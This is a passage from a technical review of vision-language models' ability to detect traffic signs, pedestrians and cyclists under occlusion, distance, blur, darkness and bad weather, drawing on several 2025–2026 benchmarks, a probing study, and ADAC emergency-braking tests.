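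Few answers score well when most of the sign is hidden, and those that do are less trustworthy. When 30% or less of the sign was visible, the stricter judge rejected 90 of the 157 answers with a quality score above 7, compared with 47 of 217 for uncovered signs. There is no text-only control, so some of the remaining successes may be lucky guesses.

### Why it matters which part is covered

As a sign is covered, its colour, outline and symbol become unrecognisable at different points. The colour fills large areas, so almost any visible fragment shows it, and a short piece of the edge is often enough to distinguish a disc from a triangle. Colour and shape together indicate the general type of sign, since red borders usually mark prohibitions and blue backgrounds mark instructions. The symbol or number, which gives the specific rule, usually appears only once, near the middle. If a rectangle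 hides the first digit of a "30", the model can still recognise a speed limit but can't determine which one. Such an answer would get a middling quality score, which may be why the average score declines smoothly as signs are covered from below.

Simple geometry shows why the position of the covered area matters. Suppose the random rectangle has the same proportions as the image and stays inside it. Once it covers more than a quarter of the image, it hides the centre wherever it lands, because it is more than half as wide and half as high as the image. When it covers half, it always hides a central area 41% as wide and 41% as high as the image. This fits Noe and colleagues' observation that, between 100% and 50% visibility, quality falls faster with random rectangles than with covering from below. In their example, covering from below leaves the hours at the top of the sign legible down to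 about 30% visibility.

At the same nominal visibility, how much of a sign's area can be seen also depends on its shape. If a sign fills the image and a rectangle hides the lower half, a disc keeps half of its area but a triangle pointing upwards keeps only a quarter. At 30% nominal visibility, the disc keeps 25% of its area and the triangle 9%, little more than the tip of its border.

Covering part of an object can affect other tasks less. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tests a specialised model, not a VLM, that estimates which way an object faces. Its accuracy falls only from 79.8% to 74.8% when a black rectangle covers 40% of the box around the object, then drops to 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%. Here too, accuracy falls steeply after half is covered, but the early losses are much smaller. Many parts of an object show its orientation, whereas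 a sign's meaning can depend on a single digit.

VLMs may also have particular trouble with partly hidden shapes. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports that, relative to people, VLMs do significantly worse on tests with overlapping or partly hidden shapes than on plain object recognition.

### A pedestrian from 5 to 50 metres

*Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether small VLMs are "shortsighted", meaning good up to about 20 m but poor from 30 m. It covers nine models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and, for comparison, the much larger InternVL3-78B.

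Their dataset, DTPQA, has two parts. *Descriptor* (2025), a companion paper by the same group, explains how they made the first part in CARLA, a driving simulator. The program places a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, saves an image, deletes the pedestrian and places a new one at the next distance. It uses distances of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 m and keeps the street and weather the same. The second part consists of nuScenes photographs sorted into the same six distances, so the scene changes along with the distance.

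The simulated images come with six types of question: whether any pedestrians are crossing, how many there are, which way one is walking, which indicator on a truck is on, what colour a traffic light is, and which traffic sign is shown. The questions about the photographs cover whether people are present, how many there are, which way they are walking and where they are. All the questions are multiple-choice. As a human baseline, 23 people answered 62 questions each.

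The results by distance appear only in charts, so there are no exact figures for near and far objects. On presence questions, most models' accuracy falls almost linearly with distance, while people remain accurate in the simulated scenes even at long range. With a linear decline, each halving of a pedestrian's width in the image lowers accuracy more than the previous one. Going from 10 to 20 m halves the width, and going from 20 to 40 m halves it again but lowers accuracy by about twice as much.

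The printed averages mix images with and without pedestrians. The human percentages only work out if the images without pedestrians count as a seventh group alongside the six distances. If the same holds for the models, the average hit rate over the six distances is:

H = (7 · average accuracy − accuracy without pedestrians) / 6

This gives the following values for people and five of the models:

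| | Hits, simulated | Hits, photographs | False alarms, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 82% | 13.0% |
| Ovis2-2B | 67% | 66% | 4.0% |
| InternVL2.5-2B-MPO | 66% | 64% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 55% | 35% | 0% |
| SAIL-VL-2B | 34% | 38% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4% | 10% | 0% |

These models are biased towards answering "no". None of the nine reported a pedestrian in any of the 180 simulated scenes without one, but even the best missed a third of the pedestrians who were there. When they fail to find a distant figure they answer "no", which is why their accuracy at long range drops below the 50% expected from guessing. People's 13% false-alarm rate probably reflects pedestrians whom the nuScenes annotators left unlabelled because they were so far away. InternVL3-78B is more accurate than the small models, averaging 85.9% on simulated scenes and 71.2% on photographs, but people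 reach 95.7% and 82.6%.

Many of the misses can't be due to missing pixels, because changing the question removes some of them. When Theodoridis and colleagues replaced "crossing the road" with "traversing the road", Qwen2.5-VL-3B's hit rate on the same simulated images rose from 4% to 28%, by the same calculation, still without a false alarm. This model was also the best of the nine at counting pedestrians in simulated scenes. By contrast, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's hit rate fell from 46% to 7% when the question became "Do you see any pedestrians currently crossing the road?" Accuracy declined with distance under every wording, so the evidence for that decline is fairly solid, but the accuracy at each distance reflects the wording as much as the model's ability to recognize pedestrians. The same group later investigated whether a model's internal activations still register a pedestrian that the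 model fails to report.

The photographs used for presence questions each show exactly one person, fully visible, so the distance results don't account for the parked cars and other pedestrians that often hide people farther down a street. The simulated scenes vary in weather and time of day, and in some night scenes nobody could see a pedestrian at 50 m. Neither half of the dataset has questions about cyclists.

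### Small signs and clear signs

The same models did much better on the sign question. On 250 simulated images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B named 86.4% of the signs correctly, compared with 82.6% for people, and the accuracy of the Qwen models hardly changed with distance up to 30 m. The weakest model, Ovis2-1B, named 51.6% correctly.

The sign question assumes that there is a sign and offers five possible answers, none of which is "no sign", so an unsure model has to guess and will be right a fifth of the time. On the pedestrian question, an unsure model can answer no, which is wrong whenever someone is there. The results therefore don't show that Qwen2.5-VL-3B sees signs well and pedestrians hardly at all.

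*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise figures for small signs. Its dataset has over a million cropped images of signs in 454 categories. One test uses only crops smaller than 30 × 30 pixels. A 60 cm sign 50 m away would be that small in a Cityscapes image.

| Model | All signs, after training | Under 30 × 30 pixels, after training | All signs, without training |
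|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.3% | 93.1% | 6.6% |
| BLIP | 94.5% | 91.8% | 14.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 94.3% | 89.3% | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 94.1% | 89.3% | 10.6% |

After training on signs, the models score only 2 to 5 points lower on small signs than on large ones. Without that training, they rarely pick the right category at any size. But the models receive signs that are already cropped and enlarged to fill their input. In a street scene, they would first have to find those 27 pixels among about 2,000. The small crops also show different signs from the large ones, so the results don't track how recognition changes as a single sign gets smaller.

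The most useful results on sign recognition in clear street photographs come from CyclingVQA, which Nakka and Nakka (2026) introduced in *From Steering to Pedalling*. Its 695 high-resolution photographs were taken from a cyclist's viewpoint in Munich and show many signs for cycle traffic, but it doesn't test whether models recognise cyclists. In one task, the model chooses a sign's meaning from up to seven answers, and in a second, the sign is marked with a box.

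| Model | Whole photograph | Sign marked with a box |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.1% | 78.5% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| DriveMM-7B | 29.3% | 30.1% |
| Random choice | 13.5% | 12.9% |

Even without blur or darkness, the best model gets about one sign in seven wrong. For most models the box makes little difference, which suggests that they can find the sign but can't interpret it. Ovis2.5 and Cosmos-Reason2, a model built partly for driving, gain about 10 points with the box, so they may have more trouble finding the sign. The comparison is rough because the first task has 465 questions and the second has 259. Nakka and Nakka also describe failures on small, distant or partly hidden signs, where models sometimes name a sign that would be plausible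 in that place instead.

The 86.4% from the simulator is much higher than the score in Munich, where the larger 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gets only 43%. The Munich signs are less familiar, and the wrong answers are chosen to be tempting. The model's successor, Qwen3-VL-8B, gets 81%, so the distance curves, which come from models available in March 2025, may well be out of date.

### How far distance resembles blur

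Distance and blur both reduce how much detail a model can distinguish. A pedestrian at 40 m is 28 pixels wide in a Cityscapes image. By a crude count, a horizontal blur of 7 pixels leaves roughly four distinguishable columns, about as many as in a sharp image of a pedestrian seven times as far away, at 280 m.

But the blur is only horizontal, so the blurred figure keeps its height and upright posture, with 96 rows of pixels compared with about 14 at 280 m. It also covers at least as many visual tokens as before, though with less contrast. A distant figure keeps its contrast but may share one token with the wall behind it. Camera blur affects the whole street, which could be a cue that a model may be missing something, while a distant pedestrian disappears from an otherwise sharp scene.

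Distance and blur also need different remedies. A longer lens or a higher input resolution recovers detail in a distant pedestrian, but enlarging a blurred pedestrian does not remove the blur. Distance also shrinks as the car approaches, although at 50 km/h the car takes only about two seconds to get from 50 m to 20 m away.

On real roads, occlusion and distance often occur together with darkness. *Beyond Scene Priors* (2026) shows a model that called a distant traffic light green although the dark image didn't contain enough information to tell its colour. It also read "no restriction" from a motion-blurred sign at night. The model had an extra component for focusing on small objects, but that component can only select among the visual tokens it receives.

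### The missing curves for pedestrians and cyclists

No VLM experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary in measured steps how blurred, bright or covered a single pedestrian is. None appears to do so for a cyclist either, although cyclists have received less attention and a small study would be easy to overlook. Cheng and Li vary blur, brightness and occlusion, but over the whole image.

*VLM-VPI* (2026) provides the closest result for a covered pedestrian. In its system, Qwen3-VL-8B describes dashboard images and a language model then judges whether the pedestrian intends to cross. The system is right in 17 of 18 cases (94.4%) when at most 15% of the body is hidden, and its accuracy is 27.7 percentage points lower under heavy occlusion. However, the test measures judgments of intention, and a system can recognise a half-hidden pedestrian without knowing what they will do next. The pedestrians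 also differ between occlusion levels, and the samples are very small.

More general evidence suggests where such a curve might end. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) applied blur and occlusion at five levels to tasks such as reading text and recognising attributes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to the level of guessing. Nearly all of the 25 models predicted that their accuracy would drop, and most overestimated the drop. When the question is whether an object is present, accuracy could fall well below guessing, since a model that answers "no" whenever it is uncertain will eventually miss every pedestrian.

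Existing tools would allow a proper experiment. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) renders each CARLA scene with and without the objects that block the view, then compares the number of visible pixels for each pedestrian. This gives the exact visible share without human labelling. An experimenter could move a parked van in front of a pedestrian or cyclist in small steps, ask the model each time whether that person is present, and include matching scenes with the van and nobody behind it. The experimenter could also blur or darken the same scenes.

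Tests should track each answer from one level of occlusion or distance to the next, as *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does with increasingly blurred images. At each blur level, it counts the answers that have stayed the same so far. If a model still says "yes" when a van completely hides the cyclist, its earlier "yes" may not have depended on seeing the cyclist either.

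## Images and tests from real night, fog, rain and snow

Recordings of real bad weather include effects that simulated blur and darkness leave out, such as reflections on wet asphalt, but they have no matching clear image. Differences between two models on the same foggy images are still fairly easy to interpret. However, when one model does worse in fog than in clear weather, the fog may not be the reason, because the streets, the traffic and often the correct answers also differ.

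### Ten VLMs asked to draw boxes

Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection*, asked ten VLMs to list every object in an image, with its class and the position and size of a box around it. These answers can therefore be compared with those of conventional detectors, and the study used two, YOLOv5, an established convolutional network, and RT-DETRv4, a newer transformer. The VLMs were current in late 2025 and include GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude 4.5 and Grok 4.

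The images come from PeSOTIF, a collection of 1,126 frames chosen because they tend to make perception software fail. SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even when no component is faulty, as when glare blinds a working camera. Some frames show natural degradation, such as rain, snow, airborne particles or difficult light. Others are "handcrafted": someone added glare or another disturbance to a real photograph. Another part of the collection tests recognition of objects, including unusual ones such as overturned trucks.

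Two rates describe how well a model draws boxes:

precision = correct boxes / all boxes drawn

recall = correct boxes / all labelled objects

Recall is the hit rate, counted per object instead of per image. A box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps the labelled box enough, usually with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 50%. Suppose an image has ten labelled pedestrians and a model draws eight boxes, six of which are correct. Precision is 75% and recall is 60%. If one of the other two boxes surrounds a real pedestrian but has an IoU of only 45%, it counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian counts as a miss, even though the model detected someone there.

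Small objects fail this test easily. If a box has the right size but sits too far to one side by a fraction s of its width, its overlap is:

IoU = (1 − s) / (1 + s)

The overlap falls below 50% once the box is off by more than a third of its width, which is less than 4 pixels for a pedestrian 11 pixels wide.

An experimenter can rank a detector's boxes by confidence score and add them in order, starting with the most confident. As boxes are added, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Zhou and colleagues average AP over all classes and also report a stricter version, averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

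VLMs fit this scheme badly because their boxes have no scores. The prompt allows them to return only the class, the box and a judgement of whether the object is safety-critical. Without a ranking, the curve shrinks to one point and AP becomes roughly precision times recall. Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they ranked the VLMs' boxes. They also don't state the score above which a detector's box counts towards recall, and a lower threshold would raise recall.

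Over the whole collection, Gemini 3 has an AP of 69.5% at the 50% threshold, higher than both detectors. ByteDance's Doubao is the next-best VLM, at 53.5%. AP can't exceed recall, so Gemini 3 must find at least about 70% of the objects, averaged over the classes. On the stricter measure, RT-DETRv4 scores slightly higher than Gemini 3, at 42.0% against 40.7%.

Zhou and colleagues publish no per-class scores, so it is unclear how much of this applies to pedestrians. Persons, riders, bikes and traffic signs are four of the eleven classes in the average. A model that scored 85% on nine classes and zero on persons and riders would also average 69.5%. Gemini 3 is unlikely to score this way, but the published average doesn't rule it out.

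### What a drawn ruler reveals about misses

Zhou and colleagues shrank each image to fit within 800 × 600 pixels before giving it to the VLMs. A Cityscapes image would become 800 × 400 pixels, and the pedestrian 40 m away would be 11 pixels wide and 38 high. They then drew a frame around the image and a ruler along its top and left edges, with a numbered mark at every tenth of the width and height, so that a model could read off coordinates.

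To find out how much the ruler contributed, they repeated the test without it:

| Model | AP at 50% overlap, with ruler | Without ruler | AP over all thresholds, with ruler | Without ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 69.5% | 52.5% | 40.7% | 30.7% |
| Doubao | 53.5% | 39.1% | 24.3% | 14.5% |

All the other VLMs in the repeat test fell below 25% at the 50% threshold, and RT-DETRv4 moved ahead of every VLM on every measure.

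Marks in the margin don't make a pedestrian easier to see, so most of the 17 points that Gemini 3 loses must come from objects that it can recognise but puts in the wrong place. The results without the ruler wrongly make most of these VLMs look close to blind on difficult roads. Some of the misses that remain with the ruler are probably placement errors too.

The size of the drops gives some indication of what goes wrong. If removing the ruler made every box slightly less exact, scores should fall more on the stricter measure, because it includes thresholds that only a nearly perfect box can pass. Doubao fits this pattern, losing 27% of its score at the 50% threshold and 40% on the stricter measure. Gemini 3 loses about 25% on both, which looks more as if a quarter of its boxes were badly misplaced while the rest stayed as exact as before. One possible cause is the coordinate format. The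 prompt requires the centre of the box as fractions of the image, and a model that learned a different format in training has to convert.

The prompt also puts VLMs at a disadvantage by asking for two decimal places, a limit detectors don't have. In an image 800 pixels wide, the second decimal corresponds to 8 pixels. The pedestrian 11 pixels wide has a relative width of 0.014, which rounds to 0.01, or 8 pixels, and rounding can also move the centre of the box by up to 4 pixels. Even if a model located such pedestrians exactly, rounding would put about a quarter of its boxes below 50% overlap, depending only on where the pedestrian stood in the image. Rounding hardly affects a nearby car 100 pixels wide, so it lowers VLM scores mainly on distant people and signs.

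### Natural and handcrafted degradation

On the naturally degraded images, Gemini 3 has the best recall and the best AP at 50% overlap. Zhou and colleagues report that leading VLMs beat YOLOv5 on recall by more than 25%, but they don't say whether they mean percentage points. They describe the result against RT-DETRv4 as a lead in one place and a close match in another, so the margin is probably small.

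The ranking changes on the handcrafted images. YOLOv5 has the highest AP at 50% overlap, while RT-DETRv4 has the highest recall and the best score on the stricter measure. Among the VLMs, Gemini 3 comes closest to RT-DETRv4 in recall, and Doubao still finds more objects than YOLOv5. The detectors therefore lead partly because YOLOv5 produces fewer false alarms or ranks its boxes better, and partly because RT-DETRv4 finds more objects.

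Zhou and colleagues attribute the VLMs' strength on natural images to reasoning about the whole scene, which they think survives the loss of local detail better than the detectors' feature matching. This is plausible, because rain leaves many consistent clues to where the road and its users are, and a model that has learned what streets look like can use them. But the VLMs lose their lead on photographs with added glare, where the explanation should also apply because the rest of the street is intact.

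The two groups also contain different streets and objects, and Zhou and colleagues report no scores for the unaltered versions of the handcrafted images. If those photographs contain more small or crowded objects, exact placement would matter more and the VLMs would fall behind even without glare. Running all twelve systems on the unaltered photographs would settle the question with little effort.

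The experiment does show that a general-purpose VLM from late 2025, with no training on this collection but with a ruler to help it, found about as many objects in real bad weather as a modern detector. This is much better than Cheng and Li's omission rates would suggest, though those came from older models and from scoring rules that themselves produced many omissions. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a VLM as a second check rather than as a replacement for detectors, because VLMs are too slow to work in real time.

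### When night is the easiest condition

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) uses yes/no questions about 108 photographs from BDD100K, of which 26 show rain, 16 fog, 25 snow, 17 night and 24 clear daylight. The questions take the driver's perspective, as in "Should the driver turn on the headlights?", and some concern pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights. A program derives the correct answers from the dataset's labels.

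Because they report accuracy separately for questions whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no, it is possible to compute hit and false-alarm rates and, from them, the sensitivity d′:

| Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Rain | Fog | Snow | Night | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 74.5% | 18.5% | 1.56 | 70.6% | 76.6% | 77.4% | 93.1% | 78.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 85.8% | 32.6% | 1.52 | 73.4% | 66.2% | 72.0% | 85.6% | 82.5% |
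| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.8% | 21.0% | 1.41 | 69.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 91.1% | 78.3% |
| SmolVLM-2.2B | 43.8% | 14.2% | 0.92 | 56.1% | 70.5% | 63.6% | 79.6% | 69.4% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 67.8% | 34.2% | 0.87 | 61.1% | 67.1% | 65.2% | 75.5% | 67.6% |
| Moondream-2B | 76.0% | 53.5% | 0.62 | 59.6% | 66.1% | 67.4% | 80.2% | 36.6% |

SmolVLM and PaliGemma have the same overall accuracy, 66.7%, and nearly the same d′, but SmolVLM wrongly answers no to 56% of the questions whose correct answer is yes, compared with 32% for PaliGemma. If such a question asked whether a person was in front of the car, a wrong no would mean the model had missed that person.

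All six models do better at night than in clear daylight. Gangisetty and colleagues attribute this to the questions, because many precautions are right at night and a model that tends to recommend them will often be correct. This explanation fits Moondream, which answers yes too often and drops to 36.6% accuracy on clear days, when headlights and reduced speed are unnecessary. It doesn't fit SmolVLM, which answers no far more often than yes. If most of the right answers at night were yes, SmolVLM should do badly then, but its accuracy is 10 points higher than in daylight.

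A simpler explanation for both models is that a model can answer the headlight question from a black sky alone, and even a small VLM can tell night from day. The night scores don't separately measure whether it can also find a pedestrian in a dark coat, because Gangisetty and colleagues average over all the questions for each kind of weather. With 17 night photographs, the scores are also sensitive to the choice of scenes.

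Rain is a more consistent problem. Every model except Moondream is 6 to 13 points less accurate in rain than on clear days. The rainy and clear photographs show different scenes, so part of the gap may come from busier streets or harder questions. The drops in the five models are also not independent evidence, because they come from the same 26 photographs.

Gangisetty and colleagues leave out answers that their program can't read as yes or no, whereas Cheng and Li count such answers as errors. Gangisetty and colleagues' scoring is therefore more lenient towards a model that becomes evasive on the hardest images, because evasive answers don't lower the model's score.

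Gangisetty and colleagues also wanted pairs of images showing the same street in different weather. They had to create these synthetically, using physical models to add fog and rain and an image generator to add snow. Across the fog, rain and snow versions combined, the vision-language models changed between 13% and 39% of their answers. Gangisetty and colleagues treat a high rate as a sign that a model uses the image. That is reasonable for a question about headlights, but the answer to whether a pedestrian is present should stay the same as long as the pedestrian remains visible, so a change may be an error.

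### Asking whether an object can be seen at all

In dense fog, "I can't tell" may be a model's most useful answer. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give it. Its images come from K-Radar, a dataset that a test car recorded by day and by night in normal weather, rain, sleet, snow and fog. The car carried a camera, a radar and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. *ObsDriveBench* renders the radar and LiDAR measurements as pictures of the scene from above, so that an ordinary VLM can take them as additional images.

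From about 1,300 test frames they derive more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions. One group asks whether a given sensor shows a particular object fully, partly or not at all. On the questions about the camera, the models score as follows:

| Model | Correct, camera questions |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.8% |
| R1-VL-7B | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 48.8% |
| ReasonDrive | 48.3% |
| Perception-R1-7B | 47.4% |
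| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.1% |
| ReCogDrive | 43.9% |
| DriveLMM-o1 | 42.0% |
| InternVL2.5-7B | 37.7% |
| Dolphins | 32.4% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 26.7% |

If the three levels are the only options, guessing would be right 33% of the time. Most models are not far above that, and the ones built for driving do no better than the general ones. Yan and colleagues' own model, which they trained on bad-weather recordings, reaches 69.6%.

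These scores measure how well a model judges an object's visibility to the camera, not recognition in the usual sense. The question already states that the object exists, so a model can see it clearly and still answer wrongly by confusing "partly" with "fully" visible. The tables don't separate results for pedestrians from those for vehicles. They also don't separate confusions between neighbouring visibility levels from the dangerous error of calling a hidden object fully visible.

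Yan and colleagues also break down scores on the observability questions by weather, for all three sensors together. They conclude that most models do best in normal weather, but their table contradicts this. The row for Perception-R1 can't be right, because its five weather scores are identical to Alpamayo's and all far below its own overall score. Of the ten other models that they didn't train themselves, only InternVL2.5, Dolphins and Alpamayo do best in normal weather. GPT-5 scores 39.6% in normal weather and 53.6% in sleet, and Gemini 3.1 Pro does best in fog.

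GPT-5 probably scores higher in sleet because the mix of correct answers changes with the weather. If "partly" is correct more often in sleet, a model that often answers "partly" will score higher there even if it recognises objects no better. Counting how often each answer is correct in each kind of weather would show whether the mix changes in this way.

Models also played a large part in making the answer key. InternVL3-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B proposed the labels and questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro refined them, and people with doctoral-level training then checked the questions. All three models were also tested. Gemini leads the models that Yan and colleagues didn't train, as one would expect if helping to make the answer key favoured a model. But the other two score only 38.7% and 34.2% on the observability questions for all sensors, and Gemini's own answers differ from 36% of the camera answers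 it helped to write.

This disagreement could have arisen because the models received the true three-dimensional boxes around the objects when they made the labels, which may have given them information that isn't in the image. Or the line between "fully" and "partly" visible may be so vague that the same model draws it differently each time. The human check hardly helps to decide between these explanations. The annotators passed 99.96% of the observability questions, but they were reviewing existing questions, and it is easy to accept a proposed "partly visible" in a borderline case. A better check would have two people judge visibility without seeing a proposed answer, and measure how often they agree.

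Models do much better on the decision questions, which ask them to choose a fallback action when visibility is poor. Most choose correctly more than 90% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 99.5%, compared with 55.1% on questions about where the risk lies and 13.5% on the observability questions. The cautious option is probably nearly always correct and, if so, a model that always recommended slowing down would do just as well. Yan and colleagues sensibly conclude that the models choose caution without identifying the hazard.

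A smaller experiment by Yan and colleagues uses real night and rain recordings from another question set, built on nuScenes. With the camera alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 64.2% of the questions correctly at night and 55.9% in rain. Adding the LiDAR picture, which shows the scene from above, raises these figures to 73.0% and 62.9%. LiDAR emits its own light, so a gain at night is expected, but the gain in rain is almost as large. This suggests that the view from above helps with the questions generally, as well as making up for what the dark camera image lacks. Results for clear days would show how much of the gain is specific to bad conditions.

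*AD2-Bench* (2025), which tests step-by-step reasoning in adverse driving conditions, gives the model even more help. It marks relevant regions or points in the image because weak vision encoders would otherwise make the reasoning harder to judge. This is a reasonable way to study reasoning, but it doesn't test whether a model would notice a cyclist without the marks.

### Snow on video

*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues, 2026) uses video instead of single images. Its benchmark, AWDB, consists of 509 dashcam-style clips of snowy and snow-free scenes, with and without a hazardous event. For each clip, people wrote a free-form description and filled in structured fields for the weather and the event. Proprietary and open VLMs then had to produce the same kind of record.

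The models recognise winter weather with 97% to 99% accuracy and accidents with 51% to 79% accuracy. If about half of the clips contain an accident, the weakest model performs about as well as random guessing.

The contrast resembles the one at night. Snow covers much of the picture for the whole clip, while an accident, like a distant pedestrian, may occupy a small area for a second or two. Near-perfect detection of snow is therefore no evidence that a model can detect people in it, although it would be enough to make a driving system slow down.

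Awad and colleagues compare the free descriptions with the human ones using standard captioning measures, several of which count shared words. Counting shared words is a poor way to detect missed road users. Suppose the human description is "A car follows a snow-covered road past parked cars and a cyclist." A description that replaces "cyclist" with "pedestrian" but is otherwise identical shares 11 of the 12 words. A second description, "Someone is riding a bicycle beside a row of stationary vehicles in the snow", shares only two, both of them "a", although it correctly includes the cyclist. Awad and colleagues also use measures that compare objects or meanings, which should handle the second description better, but these still score the description as a whole.

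The models received either one or five frames per second. The higher rate generally improved their descriptions and helped them follow the required format, especially for open models. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 m between frames at the lower rate and less than 3 m at the higher one. A child who runs into the road can appear and disappear between two frames a second apart, leaving the model no image of the child to recognize.

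### Emergency braking in production cars

Cars already on sale must recognise pedestrians in the same conditions, although nobody has established that their emergency braking systems use VLMs. The German motoring club ADAC tested several new cars at 30 km/h in artificial rain and fog in a weather hall. 4activeSystems, which supplied the dummies, reports in *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog* that many cars failed to detect a crossing pedestrian or a stationary vehicle reliably in dense fog, while the Mercedes CLA coped well even in fog and darkness. In a separate ADAC test at night, described by the news site Fakti.bg, all six cars avoided an adult dummy in a simple warning vest, but almost all braked too late or not at all for one in standard work clothes with reflective strips. All six recognised a child in dark clothes, but only the Mercedes recognised the child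 in reflective clothing with a school bag. ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors. If that is right, the cars missed pedestrians who looked unusual, even though they were brighter than the ones the cars found. In that case, a test that only darkens daytime photographs would not have revealed the problem. In the United States, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

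## Where recognition fails inside the model, and what repairs have achieved

A VLM can miss a pedestrian in an image for two reasons. The visual tokens may contain too little information about the person, or they may contain enough and the language model may still answer "no" when asked whether a person is there. A clearer image or a better encoder would help in the first case, and different training in the second. Because the answer is the same in both cases, Theodoridis and colleagues examined the numbers inside the model to tell them apart.

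### How a probe works

Their method, called probing, tests whether a very simple classifier can tell from a model's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) whether a pedestrian is in the image. They rendered otherwise identical road scenes with and without a pedestrian in the CARLA simulator, 500 of each kind at each of six distances from 5 to 50 m. They gave each image to the VLM with the question "Is there a pedestrian ahead?" and saved the activations of every layer.

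A layer produces one vector per patch, which is too much data to store for thousands of images. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors of all patches into one. For the layers of the language model, they also kept the vector of the last token, from which the model computes its next word. The probe is a weighted sum:

z = w · f + b

Here f is the saved vector, with its entries rescaled to a common spread, and w and b are weights the probe learns from labelled examples. If z is positive, the probe predicts "pedestrian". A separate probe for each layer and distance learns from 400 images of each kind. The test uses 50 images of each kind from a simulated town that does not appear in the training images.

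The probe is deliberately just a weighted sum, because a large network could learn to recognise pedestrians by itself. A weighted sum can only pick up a distinction that the model has already made fairly explicit. The test is particularly good in the last layer, where the model also uses weighted sums to score every possible next word. Information that such a sum can't extract there can hardly affect the answer.

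### At which stage presence becomes readable

The study covers six small models, two of which are versions of the same model. In all of them, the probe does no better than guessing in the first layers. By the middle to late layers of the vision encoder, it is almost perfect for pedestrians 5 to 20 m away, and it remains so through the last layer of the language model. It is less accurate for pedestrians 30 to 50 m away. At 30 m, the box around the pedestrian measures 49 × 92 pixels, about as tall as a pedestrian 40 m away in a Cityscapes image.

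Theodoridis and colleagues attribute the weakness at long range mainly to the encoder, because the gap between near and far pedestrians first appears there. But averaging over patches probably exaggerates that gap. If a pedestrian's box shrinks in proportion to distance, a pedestrian at 50 m covers less than 0.1% of the image, so the patches that show the person have very little weight in the average.

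Results from the language model's layers support this reading. For Ovis2.5 at 50 m, the probe's accuracy, corrected for guessing, rises by 32% from the first of these layers to the last. The language model receives only the visual tokens from the image, so they must already have contained the information, even though the probe couldn't detect it in their average. So information about at least some of the distant pedestrians that the encoder appears to lose does reach the language model.

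### When the information is there and the answer is wrong

The results below compare the models' own answers with the probes at 5 m. The barrel is an orange traffic barrel, and the probes use only the last token in the last layer.

| Model | Pedestrian, answers correct | Pedestrian, probe correct | Barrel, answers correct | Barrel, probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 99.0% | 99.5% | 91.0% | 100% |
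| InternVL3.5-2B | 87.0% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 94.0% | 95.7% | 100% | 100% |
| VST-3B, supervised training | 92.0% | 99.7% | 85.0% | 100% |
| VST-3B, with reinforcement learning | 91.0% | 99.9% | 86.0% | 100% |
| DriveFusionQA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

InternVL3.5 gets 13 of 100 pedestrian questions wrong. The published accuracy doesn't separate misses from false alarms, but the small models in the same group's distance study never reported a pedestrian in an empty simulated scene. If the same is true of InternVL3.5, all 13 errors are misses, and it misses 26% of pedestrians who are only 5 m away and easy to see.

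Theodoridis and colleagues call an error a perceptual failure when both the probe and the model's answer are wrong, and a cognitive failure when only the answer is wrong. Cognitive failure is clearest when the model is asked which indicator on a truck is flashing. InternVL3.5 answers at chance level (50%), while the probe is right 99.9% of the time. Ovis2.5 correctly identifies whether a bicycle is moving left or right in 49% of cases, while the probe does so in 84%.

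One possible cause is that the model's vocabulary contains many entries with nearly the same meaning, such as several spellings of "yes" and "none". These can split the probability of the right answer, so that a wrong word gets the highest probability. When Theodoridis and colleagues trained a small classifier on the scores of all the words, it often closed most of the gap by using such variants. In other cases it found nothing useful, so split probability can be only part of the explanation.

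The same study contains rare direct evidence that a model can confirm an object's presence but leave it out of a description. DriveFusionQA answered every question about pedestrians and barrels at 5 m correctly. When Theodoridis and colleagues asked it to describe the driving situation and any potential risks, it mentioned the pedestrian in 40 of 50 images at that distance and the barrel in 5 of 50. It often wrote only that the car was driving forward. The other five models, which received a more general prompt, mentioned the pedestrian every time.

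### What probing can't settle

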